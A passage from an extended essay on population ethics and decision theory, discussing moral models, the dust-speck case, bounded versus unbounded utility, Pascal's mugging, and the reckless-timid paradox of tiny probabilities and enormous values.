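Roussos applies his account to Arrhenius's impossibility theorems about populations. Arrhenius reasons that if we cannot give up any of the conflicting conditions, and a justified theory has to fit them all, then no moral theory is justified. Roussos adds that, because the theorems concern a mathematical model, this conclusion also requires that the model reveal something general about value. The model leaves out every consideration except welfare, and it assumes that a finite series of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare. The spectrum argument relies on a similar assumption about pain.

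Roussos thinks population ethicists can carry on with local models even if no consistent theory fits all our judgements. Quantum field theory and general relativity each work very well in their own domains, though physicists have not yet reconciled them. Similarly, an ethicist advising on a real policy might decide which conditions matter most for it and build a model that is openly incomplete.

This is sensible advice for someone who knows which cases the policy could produce. But the puzzles of population ethics also arise with far fewer than trillions of people. In the example by Spears and Budolfson, average utilitarianism recommends 10,000 lives barely worth living over ten good ones. A town can have 10,000 people, so a defender of average utilitarianism can't dismiss this case for its size.

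### Principles without exceptions

Many moral philosophers would reject the comparison with Newton because they are looking for principles that hold without exception. Roussos accepts that this is their aim and does not claim that all ethics is modelling. In *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, Roussos (2021) had already acknowledged that philosophers may want universal and perhaps necessary truths from formal epistemology, and that models offer something much more limited.

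Restricting the model to human scale is a serious problem for additive aggregation. Its defenders argue that a speck is as bad for person 6,873 as for person 1, and that reason has no upper limit. Anyone who accepts it and still limits the sum to a billion people has to explain what is different about the next person. The restriction therefore suits people who add up lives because the results seem right for ordinary rescues, but it is of little use to those who do so because they believe that everyone counts the same.

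The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, on whom Roussos draws, argues that physicists can carry a result from a simplified experiment into messier conditions only if the cause they isolated acts in the same way in both. The equivalent assumption in ethics is that whatever makes one outcome worse makes others worse in the same way, and separability is an assumption of this kind. People who think there is a limit to how bad any number of specks can be reject separability, and a model's success with small numbers cannot show that they are wrong.

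Arrhenius put a different objection to Roussos. If a theory sometimes permits the torture of children, we would rightly distrust it even in situations where no child is at risk. Roussos answers partly that every available theory faces counterexamples. He adds that modellers must justify the limits of a model's domain by the model's purpose and simplifications, so that "it is just a model" does not become a "Get Out of Jail Free card". A rival model that does equally well on the shared cases and also avoids the verdict about children is the better model.

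His example of a justified limit concerns prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that prioritarians treat a gamble with one child's future like a conflict between two children. A prioritarian can reply that the view is a model of how to settle conflicts between people, so a case with only one person is outside its domain.

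Such a limit is harder to find for additive aggregation in the dust-speck case. The case is the kind of conflict between people that adding up harms is supposed to settle, and only the number of people is unusual. A limit on numbers is reasonable if the purpose is to guide decisions that someone could face, but it looks like an excuse if the purpose is to find out what makes outcomes better or worse.

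Hardman and Hutchinson (2023) object to the whole approach in *Whose models?*, part of a dispute about medical ethics. Ecologists can leave things out of a model of a pond because they agree on what is relevant to the number of fish. People who disagree about ethics disagree about what is relevant, so whoever decides what to leave out takes a side. The three formulas, for example, count only how many lives a plan saves, which will not satisfy someone who thinks it also matters how a person comes to be in danger.

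Hardman and Hutchinson would rather examine real situations closely. That is good advice in a hospital, where there is a real situation to examine, but nobody can observe a population of ten trillion. If a modeller states what the model leaves out, critics can at least see what to object to.

### Wrong values, missing values and patches

People who say that a utility function breaks down at 3^^^3 lives may mean that it gives the wrong value there, that it is undefined there, or that it is an approximation that needs repair, and these claims have different consequences.

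If the value is wrong, there must be a correct one, as there is for kinetic energy at nine tenths of the speed of light. Someone who is certain that no number of specks is worse than the torture thinks the straight line gives the wrong value, so they need another function that also fits the ordinary cases. The obvious candidate caps each harm separately, which leads to the implausible break between toe pains of 3.27 and 3.28 seconds.

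A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks*, a LessWrong thread from 2011, thought instead that there was no value, because their moral judgement "does not accept" 3^^^3 dust specks as an input. They were willing to correct their factual beliefs about incomprehensibly large numbers but not their moral judgements, because they had an idea of what a perfectly rational agent would be like but not a perfectly moral one. On this view, the torture is neither worse than the specks, nor better, nor equally bad.

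Such a gap is hard to maintain, because principles that a person accepts for small cases may determine the answer in a large one. Another commenter in the thread gave an example with just four people. Suppose their pain levels are 0, 0, 1 and 2, and torture would raise the first person's to 3. Giving one unit of pain to each of the other three produces levels of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Torturing the first person produces 3, 0, 1 and 2. These are the same four levels, so anyone who thinks it makes no difference who suffers must call the outcomes equally bad.

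The commenter's own version had a trillion and one people, with pain at every level up to a trillion. It doesn't depend on grasping how large a trillion is, but it does depend on people starting at different levels of pain. Someone replied that if everybody started at zero, giving each of them one unit would still be better than torturing one person. The argument extends to that case only if an extra unit of pain is as bad for someone who feels none as for someone already in agony, and the person who replied denied this.

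If a model left the value of 3^^^3 specks undefined, an option with any chance of leading to them would also have no expected utility, because one term of the sum would be missing.

If the function is an approximation, its user can keep it and improve it where necessary. Physicists can improve Newton's formula for kinetic energy by multiplying it by 1 + ¾(v/c)². At a tenth of light speed, this reduces the error from about 0.75% to less than 0.01%. At nine tenths of light speed, the improved formula still gives only half the true energy. Holt and Laury's extra parameter was a similar correction, and it too was useful only within a limited range.

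Beckstead approximates the value of a long future by dividing history into periods and treating the value of each as independent of what happens in the others, a principle he calls Period Independence. The method is meant for futures that humanity could actually have, rather than every conceivable population. It replaces one judgement about trillions of people with many judgements about periods that each contain far fewer.

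The difficulty is then adding up the periods. Suppose a future lasts 10,000 centuries, with ten billion lives in each, and we apply the capped formula with *K* set to one million. Beckstead's method does not include this step.

| Where the cap applies | Value of the whole future |
|---|---|
| Once, to all of history | 1 million |
| Separately to each century | 10 billion |
| Separately to each year | 1 trillion |

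Period Independence rules out the first row, in which the 9,999 centuries after the first add almost no value. It does not settle how long a period should be. The length would not matter with the straight line, but here it makes a hundredfold difference, so a patch can depend on what seemed to be a bookkeeping choice.

Beckstead finds that seemingly obvious principles conflict over tiny chances of enormous value, and he has no solution. He recommends that we keep using these principles "tastefully" despite their inconsistency, because no known consistent set does better. This is a reasonable way to treat an approximation, but people with different tastes will extend it differently.

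### Which large numbers people have to face

One participant in the 2011 thread calculated that making 3^^^3 dust specks would mean turning many universes into dust. Another replied that a thought experiment is not a factual claim, and that anyone who still objects however the details are corrected must have a different objection. That reply is fair if the question is whether additive aggregation is true, but someone who only wants help with decisions can ignore 3^^^3 because that many specks is physically impossible.

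Even if a model need only be accurate at human scale, that is no reason to ignore outcomes involving billions of people. About eight billion people are alive, and *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Decisions about pandemics or nuclear weapons can affect nearly all of them. "Human scale" may mean the scale of the cases people have judged or of the decisions they make. The director's judgements stop at 100 lives, and the present population is 80 million times larger.

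Future generations make the difference larger still. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill support it with Newberry's estimates of how many lives that future could contain. The "Digital" rows include conscious computer programs as lives, assuming such programs are possible. The last column, calculated for this report, compares each total with eight billion lives under the logarithmic formula with *K* at one million, treating a future life like a life saved.

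| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives | Logarithmic value, as a multiple of 8 billion lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 | 2.0 |
| Earth, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 | 3.1 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 | 5.4 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 | 6.1 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 | 7.7 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 | 10.0 |

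Even the smallest of these futures is worth 12,500 times as much as eight billion lives on the straight line, about twice as much on the logarithmic formula, and practically the same on the capped formula. Greaves and MacAskill start by assuming that everyone's welfare should be added up, and argue that their case survives various changes to this assumption. A curve that flattened as much as the logarithmic one would remove most of the advantage the far future gets from its number of lives.

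These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the future could be much shorter or less populated. The larger totals require people or their successors to settle space. The first row requires only ten billion lives per century for about a million years, which is within the usual lifespan of a mammal species. Someone who doubts all the other rows still has to consider a number a trillion times larger than any the director has judged.

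Even 10^45 is far smaller than a tower of four 3s, which is itself far smaller than 3^^^3. It is therefore plausible that numbers as large as the one in the dust-speck case never arise, but many smaller numbers that are still far outside anyone's calibrated range do.

### Deciding outside the range

A physicist can decline to make a prediction when a formula does not apply, but a government that declines to value a risk to billions of people still has to act or not act, so it needs some other way to decide.

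Roussos recommends sensitivity analysis, in which a modeller changes the doubtful assumptions and sees whether the result changes. For a utility function, this means trying several curves that fit the ordinary cases about equally well. Suppose one plan would certainly save 100,000 people, and another has some chance of saving all eight billion people on Earth but otherwise saves nobody. The table gives expected utilities, with *K* at one million.

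| Plan | Linear | Logarithmic | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100,000 for certain | 100,000 | 95,310 | 95,163 |
| 20% chance of saving 8 billion | 1.6 billion | 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| 2% chance of saving 8 billion | 160 million | 180,000 | 20,000 |

If the chance is 20%, all three formulas favour the gamble, so the government doesn't need to know which is right. At 2%, the capped formula favours the certain rescue. The director's answers cannot settle the disagreement, so it would be misleading to present the 160 million as a result her judgements support.

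The government could then look for evidence that does not depend on extending a curve. If a lottery picks the 100,000 people saved by the certain rescue, each person has a 1 in 80,000 chance of being saved that way and a 1 in 50 chance under the gamble. The better odds are some evidence for the gamble, as they were for the coin toss that could save all ten billion. The government could also look for a reason that does not rely on the doubtful values. Charles Jones did this when he defended spending on the risks of artificial intelligence by counting only deaths among people now alive.

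When the disagreement remains, averaging the formulas can let a very improbable one determine the choice, so it isn't a neutral compromise. Suppose the government is 99% sure of the capped formula and 1% sure of the linear one. The certain rescue scores about 75,000 units higher under the capped formula, and the gamble scores about 160 million higher under the linear one. Weighted by probability, those leads are about 74,000 and 1.6 million, so the gamble wins easily. If the government followed the formula it thought most probable, it would choose the certain rescue.

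Neither procedure follows from the director's judgements or from the model fitted to them. People who use a limited model should therefore decide how they will act outside its range before they see what each procedure recommends. Otherwise they can easily choose the procedure that gives the answer they already wanted.

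## How small probabilities bring extreme outcomes into ordinary choices

It is harder to avoid putting a value on an extreme outcome when it is one possible result of an ordinary choice than when it is something nobody will ever have to choose, such as 3^^^3 dust specks. Expected utility sums over every outcome an option might have, however unlikely, and omits only those with a probability of exactly zero.

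Suppose the rescue service can either save 1,000 people for certain or fund a project that has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^15 people and otherwise saves nobody. The table gives the expected utilities when *K* is one million.

| Formula | 1,000 people for certain | One-in-a-billion chance of 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Logarithmic | 999.5 | 0.02 |
| Capped | 999.5 | 0.001 |

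The three formulas give almost the same value for the sure rescue, but under the linear formula the gamble is a thousand times better, and under the capped formula it is a million times worse. The director can't avoid this difference by considering only outcomes on a human scale, because the 1,000 people are waiting and she has to act.

Real choices can involve small changes in the probability of an extreme outcome. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) gives the example of spending money to slightly reduce the risk of an extreme catastrophe, such as one caused by climate change or a pandemic, when the same money could have prevented thousands of cases of malaria. It also discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many people might one day live in space. On Bostrom's most cautious figures, reducing the risk of losing that future by one part in 10^24 would be better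 than saving 100,000 lives.

### St Petersburg and the mugger

The earlier infinite gamble, with a 1/2 chance of saving 2 people, a 1/4 chance of saving 4 and so on, is a version of the St Petersburg gamble, which originally paid money. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that, if the prizes grow fast enough, the expected utility is infinite for any utility function without an upper limit. For the logarithmic formula, roughly squaring the prize at each stage is enough to make it infinite.

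Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007, involves only one enormous outcome. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people by magic if you refuse. You almost certainly don't believe him. But if each death counts the same, you should pay unless the probability that he is telling the truth is around 1 in 3^^^^3 or lower. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of anything.

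Even if bigger threats are less believable, their probability may not fall fast enough to offset their size. If the probability of a claim depends on how simply one can state it, the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks, because a number as large as 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write down. In the comments on Paul Christiano's LessWrong post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), one reader suggests a "leverage penalty" that would make it extremely improbable in advance that any one person's choice affects so many others, but admits to not knowing how to apply it correctly. Someone replies that the penalty would not help much anyway. If a universe can contain 3^^^3 people whose fate depends on you, it can also contain 3^^^3 people deciding what to have for lunch in much the same way as you do, and then the stakes of an ordinary lunch are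 just as large.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the problem does not depend on infinite gambles or on expected utility. In their story, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. You accept, and he then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years of life that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and you die that night.

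Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so refusing any one of them seems overcautious. But someone who accepts them all gives up a certain year of life for almost certain death.

Tomi Francis's *Summary* of the paper replaces the years with lives saved, which makes refusal harder to defend. Each new ticket increases the expected number of lives saved almost tenfold, and being content with a shorter life can no longer explain a refusal. The next table shows where someone following each formula would stop if the first ticket saves one life and *K* is one million.

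| Formula | Trades accepted | Lives at stake | Chance of saving them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |
| Logarithmic | About 1,005 | About 10^1,005 | 37% |
| Capped | 7 | 10 million | 99.3% |

The capped formula stops looking sensible at the eighth trade. Someone following the formula refuses to exchange a 99.3% chance of saving 10 million people for a 99.2% chance of saving 100 million.

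The logarithmic formula protects people less than the table suggests, because the devil can offer better terms. If the current ticket saves ten million people and each new ticket squares that number, someone following the formula accepts every trade.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if, for any finite payoff *x* and any positive probability *p*, there is a finite payoff *y* such that a chance *p* of *y* is better than *x* for certain. The opposite fault is timidity. However strictly we define a "slight" decrease in probability, a timid theory implies that for some payoff *x* and some slight decrease from *p* to *q*, no finite payoff is large enough to compensate, so a chance *p* of *x* is no worse than a chance *q* of any finite payoff.

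They prove that every theory is timid, reckless or non-transitive. Suppose a theory is not timid. Then a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight decrease in its probability, on some definition of "slight". Suppose a 0.1% decrease counts as slight. Starting from a guaranteed payoff, 20,713 such decreases bring the probability below one in a billion, and at each step a large enough payoff makes the new prospect better than the last. If "better" is transitive, a chance of less than one in a billion of the final payoff is better than the guaranteed payoff. The same reasoning works for any starting payoff and any probability above zero, so the theory is reckless.

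Even if the decreases keep shrinking as the probability approaches some level, the probability can still get past it. Once the probability is close enough to that level, one slight decrease reaches it and another goes below it.

This argument has the same form as the spectrum arguments about pain, but it is harder to resist. Everybody understands how probabilities are ordered, and there is no natural boundary between high and low ones, so no one can reply that probability changes in kind at some point, as Raph and Elif thought pain did.

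### Why flattening the curve is not enough

Expected value theory, which uses an outcome's value as its utility, is reckless exactly when value is unbounded. If value has no limit, then for any *x* and *p* some payoff is worth more than 1/*p* times as much as *x*, so a chance *p* of that payoff is better than getting *x* for certain. If no payoff is worth more than *n* times as much as *x*, then a chance smaller than 1/*n* of any finite payoff is worse than getting *x* for certain.

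Slow growth in value therefore makes no difference in the end. Someone following the logarithmic formula would give up the 1,000 people for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a large enough number of others. That number would have about 434,000 digits, but it would still be far smaller than 3^^^3.

Risk aversion is not enough either. One can model caution by curving the utility function, but the same reasoning applies unless the curve has an upper limit. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory instead gives extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. It multiplies the utility of a payoff by a function of its probability, *r*(*p*), rather than by *p* itself. Beckstead and Thomas point out that *r*(*p*) is still a fixed positive number for any given chance, so a large enough utility outweighs it.

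### What a cap costs

Most people would easily accept timidity about a single life. Francis says timidity is much harder to accept when other people's lives are at stake, and Beckstead and Thomas give several reasons why.

The capped formula can reject a large gain because of a small loss in an unlikely case. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving ten million people. We can change it so that it saves 100 million in 99 out of 100 winning cases and one person fewer than before in the remaining case. A second change raises the 100 million to a billion, but the remaining case now saves two fewer than in the original raffle. Both changes seem obviously good, yet someone following the capped formula, with *K* at one million, accepts the first and refuses the second. Saving 100 million people already brings the total so close to the cap that saving 900 million more adds less value than a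 one-in-a-thousand chance of losing one life takes away.

After the last step, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people and saves nobody in the remaining case. A theory that respects transitivity and ranks this raffle below the original must reject at least one of the steps.

A cap can also make a choice depend on places that the choice doesn't affect. Suppose a coin toss in a distant galaxy will decide whether 30 million people there are rescued, and we have two plans for people here.

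| Plan | If the coin lands heads (distant people saved) | If the coin lands tails (distant people not saved) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Saves nobody here | Saves 30 million here, in one case out of a trillion |
| Large | Saves 30 million trillion here | Saves nobody here |

The large plan has a trillion times the chance of saving a trillion times as many people. If no one lives in the distant galaxy, the capped formula ranks the large plan higher by an enormous margin. With the distant people included, the formula rates the small plan about ten times better, because the large plan succeeds only when the total is already near the cap. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every timid theory has some implication of this kind if lives in distant galaxies count.

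Caps also produce extreme caution when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose that 10^10 extra years of happy life come very close to the cap. A coin toss that gives either those years or an hour of misery would then be better than one that gives either 10^80 happy years or an hour and one second of misery, because the extra second of misery would outweigh a 10^70-fold increase in happy years.

A cap on utility also does not rule out every odd bet on a long shot. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was wonderful too. Its citizens can either modestly help everybody alive or choose an option that helps only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. If the past was wonderful, total utility is already near the cap, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. The citizens may therefore have to bet on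 the conspiracy theory.

If the badness of suffering had a limit, someone in a world close to that limit should risk adding any amount of further suffering for a modest chance of relief. This seems even worse than the same reasoning about good outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness less plausible than a limit on goodness, since an additional year of misery does not seem less bad than the one before.

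### What unbounded utility costs

Recklessness conflicts with some principles that seem almost self-evident. One is that if a gamble is better than every possible outcome of a second gamble, it is better than the second gamble. If utility is unbounded, the St Petersburg gamble is better than any finite prize, so it is better than each of its own outcomes and, by the principle, better than itself, which is impossible.

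If two people hold tickets for separate St Petersburg gambles, neither ticket is better than the other beforehand. But once the first person has played, she would gladly trade her winnings, whatever they are, for the second person's unused ticket.

Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory has this problem, even if it rejects expected utility. Under a reckless theory, there is a payoff *x*₁ large enough that a 1/2 chance of it is better than some starting payoff, then a payoff *x*₂ large enough that a 1/4 chance of it is better than *x*₁ for certain, and so on without end. A gamble that combines all these chances must be better than each of its possible outcomes. Avoiding this conclusion requires denying that one gamble is at least as good as another when it turns out at least as well in every case.

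Christiano reaches a contradiction in a slightly different way. Suppose an even chance of saving three people is better than saving one for certain, an even chance of saving nine is better than saving three for certain, and so on without end. Suppose also that a gamble has a 1/2 chance of saving nobody, a 1/4 chance of saving one person, 1/8 of saving three, 1/16 of saving nine, and so on. We can improve every outcome by replacing "nobody" with an even chance of saving one person, "one" with an even chance of saving three, "three" with an even chance of saving nine, and so on. The chance of saving one person is now half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the chance of saving three is half of 1/4, or 1/8. All the other chances are also the same as before, so we have improved every outcome and ended up with the same gamble.

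The problem gets worse if outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad. A gamble might offer a 1/2 chance of saving one person, a 1/4 chance of killing three, a 1/8 chance of saving nine, a 1/16 chance of killing 27, and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every pair is bad on balance. If we instead leave the first outcome on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, the first outcome is good and so is every pair. The gamble is therefore both better and worse than doing nothing.

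Several readers replied that no one has to accept gambles with infinitely many outcomes. One pointed out that physics may allow only finitely many possible futures, since a limited region of space and time can hold only a finite amount of information. That would avoid the contradictions, but it would not resolve the choice between 1,000 people and a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^15, which has only three possible outcomes. Christiano also thinks that anyone who takes unbounded utility seriously should assign some positive probability to facing a St Petersburg gamble, and even a tiny probability gives every option infinite expected utility.

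Infinite payoffs cause a further problem. If even a tiny chance of a large enough finite good beats any sure good, the same chance of an infinite good does too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants dividing their resources between building a utopia and looking for a way to create infinite value, which they are nearly certain is impossible. If they are reckless, they will probably spend almost everything on the search and continue as long as any doubt remains.

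### Wilkinson's argument for recklessness and Russell's reply

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. Russell examines the argument Wilkinson considers his strongest, which concerns the ancient Indus Valley. Archaeologists know little about how well people lived there. Wilkinson shows that if recklessness is false, some risky plan is no better than some safe plan when we consider the two on their own. But if we add the right kind of uncertainty about a distant population to both, the risky plan is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total of value, and more likely to reach some totals. Almost every decision theorist agrees that this makes the risky plan better, a principle called stochastic dominance.

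Suppose that archaeologists could find out exactly what happened in the Indus Valley. Whatever they found, the risky plan would again be no better than the safe one. People who reject recklessness therefore have to prefer the risky plan now, although they know they would stop preferring it once they learned the facts. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than recklessness.

Russell agrees that it is strange, but shows that reckless people have the same problem. If we make the second of two independent St Petersburg gambles slightly more generous, it is better than the first by stochastic dominance. But once we learn what it pays, it is worth less than the unplayed first gamble. So we know in advance that we will stop preferring the second gamble, whatever it pays. The principle Wilkinson uses against his opponents, together with stochastic dominance, implies that recklessness is false.

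Beckstead and Thomas's objection about distant galaxies has a similar weakness. The natural principle behind it is separability, which says that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is best. Russell gives a counterexample with three gambles on the number of happy lives. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and a separate bonus coin is tossed once.

| Gamble | First heads on toss 1, 2, 3 …, bonus coin heads | First heads on toss 1, 2, 3 …, bonus coin tails |
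|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 … | 2, 4, 8 … |
| X | 1, 1, 1 … | 3, 7, 15 … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 … | 1, 1, 1 … |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16 … | 4, 8, 16 … |

Gamble W has a 1/2 chance of 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. X and Y each have the same chances of 1, 3, 7 and so on, so W is better than either. By separability, W here and W in a distant galaxy must together be better than X here and Y there. But as the last row shows, X and Y together always produce twice as many lives as W, the same total as two copies of W.

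This matters beyond small probabilities because separability is also the main support for extending additive aggregation beyond familiar numbers. Defenders can limit separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the limited version is consistent and still supports recklessness. Russell is not sure what would justify the limit, since the idea that distant people are irrelevant does not depend on how many outcomes a gamble has. He concludes that neither argument settles the matter and that every consistent view is very strange.

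### Ignoring small probabilities

One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this view. The rescue director could then ignore the one-in-a-billion chance without capping the value of lives.

She would need to know which probabilities count as "very small". A summary of Petra Kosonen's working paper on tiny probabilities lists some proposals. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 because that was roughly a 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day, which most people ignored. Condorcet, reasoning similarly, arrived at 1 in 144,768. Monton thinks the threshold is subjective, within reason.

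A more serious difficulty is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Kosonen observes that extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055 is improbable enough to ignore, while extinction by a pandemic at some time this century is not. With fine enough descriptions, every outcome falls below the threshold and would be ignored.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the view with what they call tail discounting, which ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends except to break ties. The verdict no longer depends on how finely one describes the outcomes, but the threshold creates new problems. If the chance of creating 10^80 good lives is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, it is no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating a single life. And if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 can still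 outweigh any sure good if the prize is large enough.

Discounting small probabilities also goes wrong when many people act together. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a large number of cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. If 100,000 defences each have an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. Anyone who applies Buffon's threshold to each defence separately will launch none. Kosonen concludes that people should consider the probability that the whole group makes a difference. A commenter on the summary replies that a utilitarian compares only the options open to her, which don't include what everyone could achieve together. This objection seems right, but a utilitarian who accepts it and still discounts has no reason to launch anything.

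Kosonen thinks the distant future would still matter even if people discounted small probabilities. With a population of 11 billion and lifespans of 80 years, 12 trillion more people will live if humanity survives for another 87,000 years, even if nobody settles space. Discounting may remove 10^45 lives from a calculation, but the remaining numbers are still far outside the range in which anyone's judgement is calibrated.

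### Caps in a large universe

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill compare bounded and linear views of the future's value. They calculate that, on a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of 100 billion people living wonderful lives in our solar system. They recognise this as a reason to look for a cap on value, but the case for a cap has to account for everyone who already exists elsewhere.

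But they argue that a cap on the value of the whole universe would make little practical difference. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that humanity can add only a tiny fraction to the total value, and almost any smooth utility function is nearly linear over such a small range.

Whether this is right depends on the shape of the cap. Suppose the value of *N* lives is KN/(N + K), which also never passes *K*. If *K* is one million and nobody else exists, saving 1,000 people for certain is about a million times better than a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^15. If 10^20 people are already living good lives elsewhere, the gamble is about a thousand times better than the sure rescue, as it would be if value were proportional to the number of lives. Under the earlier capped formula, people elsewhere, like people rescued in the past, shrink the value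 of every option by the same factor, so the sure rescue stays ahead.

That stability has a drawback, which Russell's paper helps to explain. He discusses the function U(n) = −2^(−n), which has the same shape as the capped formula and, like it, ranks options without regard to what is certain to exist elsewhere. Both functions fall without limit when extended to negative numbers. If 20 million deaths count as −20 million lives saved, the capped formula gives them a utility of about −485 trillion, so no benefit, however large, could justify a 1 in 400 million chance of causing them. The formula is therefore timid about saving lives but reckless about losing them. Russell proves that, given some fairly weak assumptions, any theory that ignores what is certain to exist elsewhere must be reckless in at least one direction.

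Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider capping only the difference that humanity makes. This keeps other civilisations out of the sum, but it can violate stochastic dominance, and one still has to decide whether to cap good and bad things separately. Either choice can lead to judgements unlike anything people would say if asked about the future. Suppose that a flourishing solar system already reaches half the cap. If good and bad things have separate caps of the same size, a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars loses more than half its possible value if one part in 10^22 of it is bad. If one instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the cap, a future in which a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out the good things elsewhere becomes excellent when one happy solar system is added.

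### Where a cap would come from

People usually propose a cap on utility after seeing the problems that unbounded utility causes. Christiano calls giving up unbounded utility the easiest way out of his paradox, but adds that it isn't clear we are free to do so, because unbounded utility is a statement about our preferences. In a comment under the post, he quotes an older reply to McGee's argument for bounded utility: "The utility function is not up for grabs." The person who wrote that reply loved life "without limit or upper bound" and was unwilling to change that preference to fit a theorem.

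The objection is fair if a utility function is meant to describe what someone already wants, because a cap would then need evidence from that person's judgements. To look for that evidence, the interviewer can ask the director how small the gamble's chance of success would have to be before she preferred saving 1,000 people for certain, however many people the gamble might save. The cap is about one million if she answers one in 1,000, and about 10^12 if she answers one in a billion. But her answer depends on her intuition about tiny probabilities, and most people would find it hard to say why they chose one in a billion rather than one in a trillion.

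Her other judgements narrow the range somewhat. With a cap of one million, she would have to prefer saving three million people for certain to a 95% chance of saving all eight billion people alive. Hardly anyone would agree, so the cap must be a good deal higher. At 100 billion, the capped formula stays within about 4% of the straight line up to eight billion lives, so a cap need not distort decisions about the present population. This cap still favours saving the 1,000 people over the one-in-a-billion chance, but any cap above 10^12 reverses that preference. Her judgements about ordinary rescues give her no reason to choose a cap of 100 billion over one of ten trillion. If she picks the lower one because it gives the answer she wants about the gamble, those judgements don't support her choice.

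She could set the cap at the value of the best future that physics allows, but the cap would then rise with the size of the universe, and a discovery in astronomy could change the right choice between two rescues on Earth. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject a similar idea for comparing moral theories on much the same grounds. In the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. It would be absurd if that discovery had changed how much weight anyone gave a moral theory when choosing between options whose effects were already known.

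Even a well-supported cap might not determine what she should do, because she could not be certain it was right. Beckstead and Thomas apply Harsanyi's theorem to moral theories instead of people. If someone maximises expected utility under each theory and overall, and follows the theories whenever they all agree, their overall utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' functions. One unbounded function in the sum makes the total unbounded, however small its weight. A person who gives additive aggregation any credence will then be reckless. Beckstead and Thomas note that this can be seen as an objection to treating moral uncertainty this way, and some philosophers would follow only the theory they find most probable.

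### Using both approaches

Beckstead, whose 2013 dissertation contains an earlier version of the devil's paradox, would use each method where it gives plausible results, rather than judge each case by intuition or apply a single method everywhere. The director might add up lives when she compares ordinary rescues, and switch to a cap when a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff would otherwise determine her choice.

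This is probably close to what careful people already do, and it avoids the worst results of both approaches. The obvious objection is that it has no principle behind it. If the director chooses between the formulas by looking at their answers, her judgement about extreme cases determines the result, and she can't learn from either formula that her judgement was wrong.

Her choices may also be inconsistent. If the devil offered his trades one at a time, she would use addition for each, because a 0.1% reduction in probability is ordinary, and she would accept them all. But she would use the cap to compare the last ticket with the first, and would choose the first. She would then prefer each ticket to the one before it but the first to the last, so mixing the approaches makes her preferences intransitive.

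Beckstead still replies that no known consistent set of principles does better. A person who sees the whole series coming can at least decide in advance to stop after a fixed number of trades. But if she stops after the hundredth, she has to explain why she refused the next one, which offered ten times as many lives for the same small reduction in probability as all the others.
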